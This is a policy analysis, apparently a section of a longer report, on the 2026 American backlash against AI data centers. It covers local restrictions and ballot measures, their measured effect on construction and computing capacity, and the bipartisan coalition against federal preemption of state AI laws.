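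Water is a weaker objection nationally than locally. In 2023 American data centers directly used about 17 billion gallons, less than half of what the country's public water systems supply in a day. Use has grown since then. But one large data center in a dry county can take a noticeable share of the local supply, especially if it cools its chips by evaporating water. Noise is an even more local problem. Fans and backup generators can make life miserable for the nearest neighbors, but few people would hear them from three miles away.

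Residents are right that a data center brings few permanent jobs, since most of the work ends when construction does. Tax gains vary by county, so Miklian is too sweeping in describing them, along with the job gains, as typically slim. Data centers provide roughly a third of the revenue of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of them. A county that gives away most of the tax to attract a project will do much worse.

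Some opponents object to AI itself. University of Virginia researchers compared attitudes to data centers, warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills in a randomised survey experiment summarised in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026). They concluded that people judged data centers as part of the AI industry, but judged the other facilities on their own pros and cons. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) similarly treats the land-use disputes as a proxy for worry about AI's effect on jobs and daily life. Reducing a data center's noise would not address that worry.

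Many people who want AI don't want a data center near their home. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55% of supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, but only 29% would support a data center within ten miles of their home.

### How quickly opinion turned

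In January 2026, 28% of Americans opposed having a data center built within three miles of their home. By October, 50% did, according to the POLITICO poll reported in the Governors' Wind Energy Coalition's *Poll* (2026). Opposition rose 22 points in nine months, which is too fast for generational replacement to explain, so this is a period effect and could reverse.

Other polls found similar or greater opposition. Political Wire reports that CNBC's October poll found 63% opposed to a nearby AI data center and 13% in favor. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* describes a poll published three weeks after the election. The percentage depends on the wording, but local data centers do not come close to majority support in any of these polls.

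Opposition is stronger among Democrats than Republicans. CNBC found that 80% of Democrats opposed a nearby data center and 4% supported one, while 24% of Republicans and Republican-leaning voters supported one. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reported in July that views had become more negative and more polarised over six months.

CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reports that in June few people said they knew a lot about data centers. That might have made their views easy to change, and opposition rose as the subject got more attention. Sam Chen, a Republican strategist quoted in the POLITICO story, thinks people at first like the prospect of jobs, then turn against a project once they hear how much water and power it would use.

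### Six hundred local restrictions

Miklian assembled the most complete record of how local governments have responded to local opposition to data centers. He matched 2,191 data center projects to 603 local moratoria and other restrictions in 445 counties. Local governments adopted 11 of the restrictions before 2025, 58 in 2025, and 534 in the first ten months of 2026.

The growth is real, but the list of restrictions probably overstates it somewhat. Its compilers searched systematically only from May to July 2026, by which time older pauses may have lapsed and left little trace. They also marked 234 of the 603 records for further checking.

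The 445 counties are about 14% of all American counties, but much less than 14% of the land is off limits. A county is counted if any city or township inside it adopts a restriction, and a city's rule applies only within the city. By October, some of the restrictions had expired or been replaced, though most were still active.

Miklian found no data center project in 256 of the 445 counties. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood 2026) reports that Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on "mega data centers" a week after the November election, even though it had no applications for one. A council gives up little by passing such a measure, just as Mendocino County gave up little when it banned genetically modified crops that hardly anyone there was planting. These measures may still deter developers, but there is no record of the projects that developers decided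 not to propose.

Local governments that restrict data centers tend to do so soon after a company announces a project, if they do so at all. In a typical month, about one county in a thousand adopts its first restriction. In the month of an announcement and the five months after it, the monthly rate was 1.76 percentage points higher than in counties without an announced project, after adjusting for the calendar month. In the following six months, it was 0.38 points higher.

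Miklian argues that local news helps residents act in time. In 60% of counties with at least three local outlets, journalists had covered a project by the month it first appeared in his records, compared with 40% of counties with fewer outlets. Coverage may help residents get to hearings, but it did not clearly lead to restrictions. Over the next five months, 11 of 82 counties with coverage adopted one, as did 10 of 82 without it.

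### Do the restrictions stop construction?

To find out whether restrictions work, Miklian examined 898 projects whose county and month of announcement he knew. For 110 of them, a local government in the same county had adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement. He checked which projects had started construction by October 2026. The last column shows how the chance of a start differed from that of projects without an early restriction, after adjusting for announcement month and size.

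| | Projects | Started | Share started | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No early restriction** | 788 | 370 | 47% | – |
| **Early restriction** | 110 | 18 | 16% | −7.9 points |
| **Early restriction after recorded protest** | 71 | 17 | 24% | −1.4 points |
| **Early restriction with no earlier protest recorded** | 39 | 1 | 3% | −20.2 points |

The raw gap between 47% and 16% is a misleading measure of opponents' success. Most restrictions date from 2026, so most of the projects that faced one early were also new. Companies announced 86 of these 110 projects in 2026 and had at most ten months to start building them.

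Suppose, for illustration, that restrictions have no effect, and that 60% of projects announced before 2026 have started, compared with 5% of those announced in 2026. The restricted group has 24 older projects and 86 newer ones, so about 19 of the 110 would have started, or 17%. If the other group had 600 older projects and 188 newer ones, about 369 of the 788 would have started, or 47%. The difference in project age alone would then produce almost exactly the gap in the table.

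Miklian addressed this problem by comparing projects announced in the same month and adjusting for their size, which shrank the gap from 31 points to 7.9. The 95% interval runs from 16.8 points fewer starts to 2.0 points more, so the data are consistent with a substantial effect, a small one or none. A reduction in starts is more likely than an increase, but the study doesn't establish that there was a reduction.

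The restrictions may not have caused even the adjusted gap. A project with weak finances or no power connection may fail whatever the council does. Of the 24 restricted projects that developers cancelled, ten were cancelled before the restriction and six in the same month as it. But matching by county probably hides some of the effect, because it counts projects that the restriction never covered, such as the exempted project in Independence. Without that project, the gap grows to 8.8 points.

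Almost the whole gap came from places with no recorded protest before the restriction (bottom two rows). This surprised Miklian, who had expected restrictions to work best where residents had organised first. The difference between places with and without earlier recorded protest is 18.8 points, with an interval of 6.7 to 31.1 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

This doesn't mean that protest backfires. Miklian suggests that a permit application gives residents something definite to fight, but may also exempt the project from a moratorium that covers only new applications. If so, protest tends to appear around projects that are already well advanced and would be hard to stop anyway. A council that acts earlier does so before developers have spent much on the site.

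The records of protest are also incomplete. Some of the 39 projects with no recorded protest may have faced opposition that newspapers didn't report, and others may have been too far from starting construction for anyone to notice them.

### The ballot measures of November 2026

Bonatesta (2026) counted 41 local measures on data centers that were on the ballot on 3 November, in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. In 40 of them, voters limited data centers or refused to support them.

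| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Full ban on data centers** | 5 | Approved |
| **Partial ban, such as on large data centers only** | 12 | Approved |
| **Six-month moratorium** | 3 | Approved |
| **Zoning rules** | 2 | Approved |
| **Voter approval for large projects** | 2 | Approved |
| **Financial guarantees from developers** | 1 | Approved |
| **Non-binding statement of opposition** | 2 | Approved |
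| **Non-binding statement of support** | 7 | Rejected |
| **Rezoning for a data center** | 4 | Rejected |
| **Other permission or terms for a project** | 2 | Rejected |
| **Review of industrial projects, including data centers** | 1 | Rejected |

The last row is the exception, a proposal in Harwood, North Dakota, to require reviews of certain developments. Miklian counts 42 wins for data center opponents out of 42, but he included only questions specifically about data centers, which excludes Harwood. He found 29 successful restrictions where Bonatesta found 27, and both count 13 defeats for measures that favoured data centers. The counts differ because they include different measures, but both show opponents winning all or nearly all of them.

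Support for the restrictive side ranged from 60% to 88%, with a median of 77%. Of the 38 places that Miklian could match to the 2024 presidential results, 29 had voted Republican. In Trenton, Ohio, where Trump won 77% of the two-party vote, about 80% supported the restrictive side.

The places that have voted on data centers are not a fair sample of the country, because the question usually reaches the ballot where people are already angry about a data center. Four of the measures concerned a single $6 billion project in Wilmington, Ohio. Opponents needed only 1,122 valid signatures to force a vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. A proposed statewide ban in Ohio on data centers over 25 MW needed 413,487 signatures and never went to a vote.

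Even so, it is remarkable that opponents won every contest by at least 20 points. In California, support for labels on genetically modified food had collapsed during an expensive campaign against them. Opposition to the data centers did not collapse in the same way, perhaps because neighbours who have seen the site plans are harder to persuade than shoppers who have barely thought about food labels.

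Seventeen of the 27 successful restrictions were full or partial bans. Grove City, Ohio, was more flexible, requiring voter approval for developments that exceeded set limits on land, power or water and adopting enforceable standards for developments' effects on the community. Perry, Ohio, asked developers seeking certain tax breaks to provide financial guarantees. A company could in principle meet both towns' requirements, though Grove City's voters could still reject a development that exceeded the limits.

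Voters have been more favorable to a project that was already under way. *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026) reports that on 1 December, Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center under construction there. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) had noted that the vote was about financing and did not directly decide whether to build. Two more towns, in Maine and North Dakota, were due to vote later that month.

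### State and federal action

Fourteen state legislatures have considered restrictions on new data centers. Maine nearly enacted the first statewide moratorium in April 2026, when its legislature approved an 18-month pause on new facilities over 20 MW. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because lawmakers would not exempt a project in Jay, a town that had struggled since its mill closed. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) notes that Maine ended tax incentives for data centers anyway and set up a council to recommend rules.

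New York went further. Its legislature passed a 12-month freeze on permits in June (Dalban, 2026, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*). Governor Kathy Hochul's office thought the bill needed more work, so on 14 July she signed an executive order that pauses state permits for new data centers of more than 50 MW for up to a year while regulators write standards for their power use, water use and environmental impact. Trump demanded that she reverse the order, and she refused (Stan, 2026, *Trump calls New York's data centre pause a 'terrible decision'*).

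Large projects seeking more than 12 gigawatts were waiting for grid connections in New York when Hochul signed the moratorium order. That figure overstates the order's effect because it includes projects other than data centers, and because developers often request connections for projects they never build. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) also notes that the largest data centers had mostly gone to other states.

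Other governors have tried to satisfy opponents without pausing development. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania issued an order restricting development in August after his proposal stalled in the legislature (Zimmermann, 2026, *Shapiro signs executive order restricting data center development*). Maryland's Wes Moore proposed rules in September but declined to call for a halt (Willis and Wintrode, 2026, *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan*).

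The federal government has mostly tried to speed up construction. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) is an executive order on federal permits, which don't help a developer who can't get a county to rezone the land. Trump has since tried to make data centers more acceptable. In March 2026 technology companies voluntarily agreed with him to generate or supply their own electricity, and in October he urged developers to pay communities a "dividend".

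Such payments could be cheap for developers. On a $6 billion project, $60 million for the town would add 1% to the cost. They might win over people who worry about taxes or bills, but probably not people who object to AI.

Trump could also try to override the restrictions. Overcash's *How Trump can fight data center bans* (2026) argues that Trump already has the legal tools to override state moratoria. States seem less likely to override local restrictions themselves. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) notes that states have overridden local limits on housing, but expresses doubt that they will do the same for something as unpopular as data centers.

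Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a nationwide moratorium on new AI data centers until Congress passes national safeguards. Companies could not avoid it by building in another part of the United States, as they could with a state or local pause. They would have to wait for action that only the government could take, as builders did under California's nuclear waste law.

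The proposal has little chance of becoming law soon. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) found that only 16% of the 393 winners it had analysed supported a ban or moratorium at any level of government. Another 62% preferred regulation or conditions. Of the 34 governors elected, 35% supported a ban or moratorium.

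State and local governments have continued pursuing limits on data centers since the election. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to June 2027. In early December, a bill with stricter rules than Hochul's order was on its way to her desk (Dalban 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*). Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, backed new regulations that week, while environmental justice groups pressed for a moratorium (Sundberg 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*).

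### The effect on computing capacity

The most quoted figures on stalled projects come from Data Center Watch, a research project that sells reports on the political risks of building. Its *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* gives Data Center Watch's second-quarter count as 45 projects worth $68 billion. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that an estimated $64 billion of planned investment was halted in the third quarter.

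These sums are large even by the standards of the AI industry. In early 2026, the four biggest builders, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, planned to spend a total of around $650 billion that year, mostly on data centers and chips. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Center Capex Grows in U.S., But Some Cracks Start to Appear* reports that they later raised their plans. Subtracting the blocked projects from the total would be misleading, because stalled projects are often not abandoned.

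Some of the blocked or delayed projects go ahead a few months later. A project that stalls in January and again in May can appear in two quarterly totals, so adding the quarters may count it twice. Developers often propose several sites when they need only one, and some never had the money or electricity to build. A company that loses a site it needed can look for another.

Data center companies have a strong reason to keep looking for sites. In the first half of 2026, construction was at a record high, capacity in the main American markets had reached 10.9 GW, and only 1.4% of it was vacant, according to the property firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026). American utilities that gave up on reactors in the 1970s had far more power stations than they needed. Data center companies can't build fast enough to meet demand, so they are less likely to give up because one county turned them down.

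Data center construction is also shifting within the country. Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia, long the world's largest market, in the amount under construction. Local opposition may be one reason, but power is also scarce in Virginia. Most counties have no recorded restriction on data centers, although many of them lack the power lines and fiber-optic cables a large one needs.

The rough estimate in the table starts from the third-quarter figure of $64 billion, or $256 billion a year, because that figure appears to leave out projects that were only delayed. The result is then compared with $600 billion of annual American spending, a round figure based on the companies' plans. The percentages in the first two rows are guesses.

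| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of halted investment that would otherwise have gone ahead** | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| **Share of that with no replacement elsewhere in the country** | 15% | 33% | 60% |
| **Investment lost each year** | $12 billion | $42 billion | $108 billion |
| **Share of annual spending** | 2% | 7% | 18% |

The result depends on the guesses and on what the $64 billion includes. The true loss is larger if that figure leaves out the chips, which can cost more than the building, and smaller if many of the projects failed for reasons unrelated to opposition.

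Miklian's data provide a separate check and suggest a figure towards the lower end. If early restrictions caused the entire adjusted gap of 7.9 points, they prevented about 9 starts among the 110 projects. Companies started 388 projects in his sample, so the loss is about 2%. With the largest gap in his interval, the loss would be 18 starts, or between 4% and 5%. These estimates do not count projects that opponents stopped without a formal restriction, such as by defeating a rezoning, or projects that developers never announced because they expected a fight. They also do not account for relocation, which would make the national loss smaller.

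These calculations suggest that opposition is reducing the country's new data center capacity by between 2% and 10%. The percentage effect on total capacity is smaller because existing data centers keep running.

Delays also reduce capacity, but by less than headlines suggest. Suppose US capacity grows by 25% a year and opposition delays a tenth of new data centers by six months. At any given time, the missing capacity would be 5% of a year's additions, or just over 1% of existing capacity. Even that estimate is too high if the projects would have been late anyway. For example, a one-year moratorium adds no delay if a project must wait two years for a power connection. Such waits may be common. Patrizio (2026) reports in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that as much as half of the capacity due that year could be late.

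Some companies will build abroad. OpenAI and its partners are already developing a very large site in Abu Dhabi, although American export rules limit where companies can send the best chips. American offices can use a model trained in Abu Dhabi as easily as one trained at home, so building abroad lowers American capacity without slowing AI much.

The loss could grow quickly if opposition spreads to the places where companies now go instead. The largest builders had mostly avoided New York before its order, but a similar order in Texas or Georgia would be far harder to get around.

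## The alliance of left and right in American AI politics

The AI industry's opponents in Washington come from both parties, as they do at county hearings. In 2025 populists of the left and the right helped stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. They have had less success passing rules, partly because they want the rules to do different things.

### The 99 to 1 vote

State legislatures have been much more active on AI than Congress. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The industry wanted Congress to preempt these laws. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Senator Ted Cruz that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation" (Brown and O'Brien, *Senate pulls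 AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, 2025).

Cruz, a Republican, floated a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025, and House Republicans put one into President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The moratorium was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). The Senate version would have limited certain federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure to states that held back on AI rules.

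Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The compromise would have lasted five years and spared some laws that protect children or stop AI from copying musicians' voices, which matters to Nashville's music industry. Blackburn backed out and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to delete the whole provision. The amendment passed 99 to 1 in the early hours of 1 July 2025, and Cruz himself voted for it.

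The margin makes the alliance look stronger than it was. Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, so four Republican votes were enough to delete the provision if every Democrat also voted to delete it. Once Blackburn changed sides, the remaining supporters had little reason to go on record for an unpopular measure that was about to lose. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, noted that only hours earlier the moratorium had looked as if it might survive.

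### Who joined, and what they wanted

The moratorium's opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and organisations from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Senate Commerce Committee statement of Senator Cantwell's views. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* adds Senator Bernie Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives, and far-right populists such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

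| Group | Main complaint | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| **Sanders and other progressives** | Job losses and the power of billionaires | National safeguards, and no new AI data centers until they exist |
| **Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley** | The power of a few large companies | Federal regulation of AI |
| **Republican governors** | Interference from Washington | Freedom to write their own laws |
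| **Unions** | Replacement and surveillance of workers | Limits on both |
| **Parents and child-safety groups** | Chatbots that harm children | Rules for chatbots, and companies that answer for the harm |
| **Religious conservatives** | Moral danger and harm to families | A say in how government regulates AI |

Some of these aims conflict. Sanders and Bannon want the federal government to regulate AI, while the governors want regulation left to the states. Both groups could oppose the moratorium because it would have blocked state rules without adding federal ones.

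Republican state legislators also had their own laws to defend. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, told Transformer that the moratorium would have undone a child-protection law the legislature had just passed, and that the legislature would not meet again for two years. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued a chatbot maker over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, wrote to Congress that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products without accountability.

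Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has complained that a handful of companies are gathering unprecedented capital, information and political power. Brookings pairs this with a very similar complaint from the progressive senator Elizabeth Warren. Hawley's usual partner on AI bills is Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* quotes a prediction that such partnerships could spread to pairs as unlikely as Sanders and Florida's conservative governor, Ron DeSantis.

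Many of the people behind these politicians are new to politics. The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) describes Bart and Amy Snyder, farmers in Indiana who learned that a company would build a data center 300 yards from their home. They started a campaign to unseat three county officials who had supported it. In Boise, Idaho, a musician formed a group with his wife, a band teacher, to demand AI legislation after he found that AI had made songs out of copyrighted music. The two couples would probably want very different laws.

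### Trump's executive order

Congress also declined to put preemption into its annual defence bill, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026). Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025, printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and withhold some of the remaining broadband money from states that have them.

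A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade judges to strike it down. The threat to withhold funding may work faster, since a poor rural state might drop a bill rather than risk losing the money.

Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. The first two exceptions would satisfy some of the moratorium's angriest opponents, which might have split the alliance. But the exceptions limit only what the advisers may propose to Congress, so the order doesn't stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law. The data center exception also still allows "generally applicable permitting reforms", which could weaken local control over construction.

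The White House published its proposal in March 2026. It combined protections covering children, intellectual property and energy costs with sweeping preemption of state laws, as Lennett explains in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (2026). It would also have shielded developers from some lawsuits and created no new regulator. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) warned that a lack of consensus in Congress could cause it to fail.

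### Federal rules in exchange for preemption

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but still let them regulate how people use AI. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model escaping human oversight. Independent auditors would have checked them twice a year, and violations could have cost up to $1 million a day.

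Safety groups opposed the bipartisan AI draft even though it was safety regulation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts state laws. NetChoice, an industry group, supported the effort in general but objected to the "aggressive" audits.

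The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covers only the very largest developers, those that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" on those developers for risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation again objected to preemption in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and also objected that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

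On 19 November, two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan announced that the bill would set a floor rather than a ceiling. A federal floor lets states set stricter rules but not weaker ones. If federal law requires one audit a year, for example, a state can require two under a floor but not under a ceiling. Trahan has published only a summary of the change, so its exact effect is uncertain.

If the federal rules are only a floor, companies have much less reason to support the bill, because they would have to obey those rules and still face stricter ones in some states. AI companies are in a weaker position than the food industry was in 2016, when it won a federal GMO labeling law that overrode Vermont's. Campaigners gave up little by settling then because most states had no labeling law, whereas AI campaigners could lose many existing state laws.

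The CCIA, a trade group, says preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so 94% of the benefit depends on how much state laws slow the use of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the CCIA chose the assumptions. Habit, liability and old computer systems would still slow adoption even if every state law disappeared.

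Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so passing strict federal rules over his veto would require many Republican votes. Trump also needs Democratic votes to get a law preempting state AI laws through Congress. For now, state laws will most likely remain in force. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) also expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, though it considers a federal standard possible. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees divided government as a chance for light regulation.

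### AI populism

Populists see politics as a struggle between ordinary people and a self-serving elite. In *AI populism's warning shots*, the journalist Jasmine Sun (2026) applies this idea to AI, defining AI populism as a worldview that treats AI as both a normal technology and "an elite political project to be resisted." In this view, billionaires are pushing AI on an unwilling public so they can lay people off and watch them more closely.

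This explains why better products may not win AI populists over. A person might agree that a chatbot writes good letters, or that self-driving cars prevent some crashes, and still oppose both technologies because of who controls them. Sun thinks the same feeling lies behind fights over data centers, artists' campaigns against colleagues who use AI, and, at the extreme, violence. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, and in Indiana someone fired 13 shots at the door of a councilman who had approved a data center. Sun does not claim to know what motivated the attackers.

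Sun also thinks politicians use AI to justify things they already wanted. For Sanders, AI is a new reason for public health insurance or a tax on billionaires. If Sun is right, the alliance's members may care less about AI than about older goals they disagree on.

The writer Brian Merchant objects to the term "AI populism". In a passage quoted by the newsletter precariatmusings in *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, he calls it "really just '21st century populism'". He says people see AI as an extension of an economy that was already unfair. The newsletter attributes the backlash to about half a century in which the elites of English-speaking countries enriched themselves. It argues that Chinese people are more relaxed about AI because their leaders have delivered rising living standards.

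The evidence supports part of each view. In the Harvard poll, slightly more young Americans saw the power of large corporations as a serious threat to their finances than saw AI replacing jobs as one, which fits Merchant's account. But the University of Virginia experiment, in which people judged data centers as part of the AI industry, suggests that some of the hostility is specific to AI. Germans also prefer safety to innovation about as strongly as the British do, which fits badly with the newsletter's focus on English-speaking countries.

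Safety tests could reassure people if they mainly fear what AI systems might do, but will do little if they mainly resent who profits. In that case, money might do more. Sun favours a "grand bargain" that shares the gains from AI, though she says she doesn't know what it would contain.

### The industry's money

The AI industry spent heavily on the midterms but was divided over which candidates to back. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, supports candidates who favour rapid AI development. It had reportedly raised $125 million by April 2026 (Tran, 2026, *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*). A rival network funded by Public First Action supports candidates who favour safety measures. Its only disclosed donor at that point was Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

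Leading the Future's affiliates gave to candidates of both parties, which makes sense because the AI industry needs votes from both. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, thinks AI leaders want regulation that doesn't do "too much" and will court both parties to get it.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that super PACs favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. This doesn't prove that voters punished candidates for taking the money, because Democrats did well across the country and Republicans with industry support might have lost anyway.

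A simple count of wins would also be misleading, because a group that backs 40 safe incumbents and 10 candidates in close races will win 80% of its contests even if it loses every close one. Donors may also care more about access than about winning seats, since a safe incumbent who didn't need the money may still take their calls.

Tran found that both networks' advertising was mostly about innovation, regulation and competition with other countries, while residents were angry and worried about power bills and water. The industry's spending in food-label campaigns had worked partly because shoppers cared about its main argument, higher prices, but on data centers the opponents are the ones who can talk about household bills.

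### Did AI decide the midterms?

AI was visible in the campaign, but few voters named it as their reason for choosing a candidate. Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last in his firm's post-election poll, at 1%. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that the same respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on.

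These answers are compatible because the first question measures salience, while the second measures opinion among people who may rarely think about the subject. The wording of the second question also implied that some industries deserved a crackdown, so the answers probably overstate support for one.

Survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts think AI mattered more. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), they argue that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have contributed to the party's losses. Their August poll found that 65% of Americans opposed a data center in their community. But opposition to data centers doesn't show how anyone voted, and many of those opponents would have voted for Democrats anyway.

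By a rough calculation, the direct effect could have been small. Suppose the 1% who voted because of AI would normally have split evenly, but 80% of them chose Democrats. The Democratic margin would grow by 0.6 percentage points, which would change only the closest races. If these voters were concentrated in a few districts, the effect there could have been several times larger.

The calculation leaves out voters who were angry about data centers but told pollsters they cared most about the cost of living. A Democratic billboard in Minnesota combined the two issues: "We need lower prices, not data centers." In 2025 Democrats won two seats on Georgia's utility commission by more than 25 points after campaigning largely on power bills. Those races were an unusually favorable test, because the commission regulates electricity companies and voters had little else to judge the candidates on.

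Candidates didn't always gain by turning against data centers. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, noted that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more sceptical of them as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Mamo took their shifts as a sign of public pressure, although he hadn't seen their private polls. Such pressure on candidates may be the backlash's most important electoral effect, since a governor who fears losing votes may change policy even if few votes are at stake.

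Technology shares lost about $2.5 trillion in the days after the election, according to Smith and colleagues. Share prices move for many reasons, but a fall that large suggests some investors expected the new Congress to cost AI companies money.

### Are the parties moving apart?

Both Republican and Democratic towns voted to restrict data centers in November. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Mills, saw little difference between the parties in those votes. National polls show a wider gap. In the University of Massachusetts survey, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed a local data center. The CNBC and POLITICO polls also found stronger opposition among Democrats, and POLITICO's found that views grew more polarized in the first half of 2026.

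A majority of Republicans in the Massachusetts survey were still opposed, so the two parties' voters differ mainly in how many object. An alliance can survive that difference, but party leaders are a greater danger to it because they can turn the issue into a test of party loyalty.

Before AI became the main issue, a similar alliance of populists from both parties worked for tougher antitrust action against large technology companies. Axios' *How AI fractured the bipartisan anti-Big Tech alliance* (2025) reports that it fell apart as Trump courted technology executives and promoted AI. Right-wing populists lost their influence over the administration, though their opinions had not changed.

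The alliance against preemption is better protected than the one on antitrust. Federal antitrust enforcement depends on people the president appoints, while state legislators and governors have their own voters and laws to defend. A Republican governor can oppose preemption on states' rights grounds without appearing to side with Sanders.

Democrats have a strong incentive to make the issue their own because Trump is closely identified with the industry. That would help them in elections but make it harder for Republicans to join them. Democrats are also divided. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* reports that in January 2026 eleven advocacy groups complained that the leaders of a new House Democratic commission on AI had deep ties to large technology companies. Mamo himself doesn't think the country should ban data centers, because some regions want economic development.

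### The fracking precedent

Fracking shows how a local dispute can become a partisan one. Drillers force water, sand and chemicals into rock to release oil and gas. In the early 2010s neighbours, some of them in conservative places, complained about noise, lorries and the risk to their water. In November 2014 nearly 59% of voters in Denton, Texas, approved a ban on fracking within the city, though the surrounding county had voted almost two to one for Mitt Romney, the Republican presidential candidate, in 2012.

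The ban lasted about six months. In May 2015, Governor Abbott signed a law that stopped Texas cities from banning fracking. Oklahoma passed a similar law that month. In New York, the administration of Democratic governor Andrew Cuomo had announced a statewide ban in December 2014. By 2016, 55% of Republicans favoured fracking, compared with 25% of Democrats, according to Gallup. In the 2020 presidential campaign, Sanders and Warren promised to ban it nationally, and Trump used the issue against Joe Biden in Pennsylvania.

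The division wasn't complete. Maryland's Republican governor, Larry Hogan, signed a fracking ban in 2017. But the largest oil fields were in states whose leaders wanted the drilling, and American oil production more than doubled between 2010 and 2019.

If data centers follow the same course as drilling, Democratic states will restrict them and Republican states will override local restrictions. Construction would then move to Republican states rather than stop. It could move more easily than drilling did, because data centers need power and land but not a particular rock formation. A partisan backlash would therefore slow the AI buildout less than the present bipartisan one, which can block projects in both Republican and Democratic counties.

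Republican leaders may find it harder to do with data centers what they did with fracking. Many landowners earned royalties from oil and gas wells, so drilling had defenders in the countryside. The money from a data center usually goes to the person who sells the land and the government that taxes it, while the neighbours get the noise. Trump's proposed community "dividend" would spread the money more widely, and might win data centers some of the defenders they lack.

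### Populists in other countries

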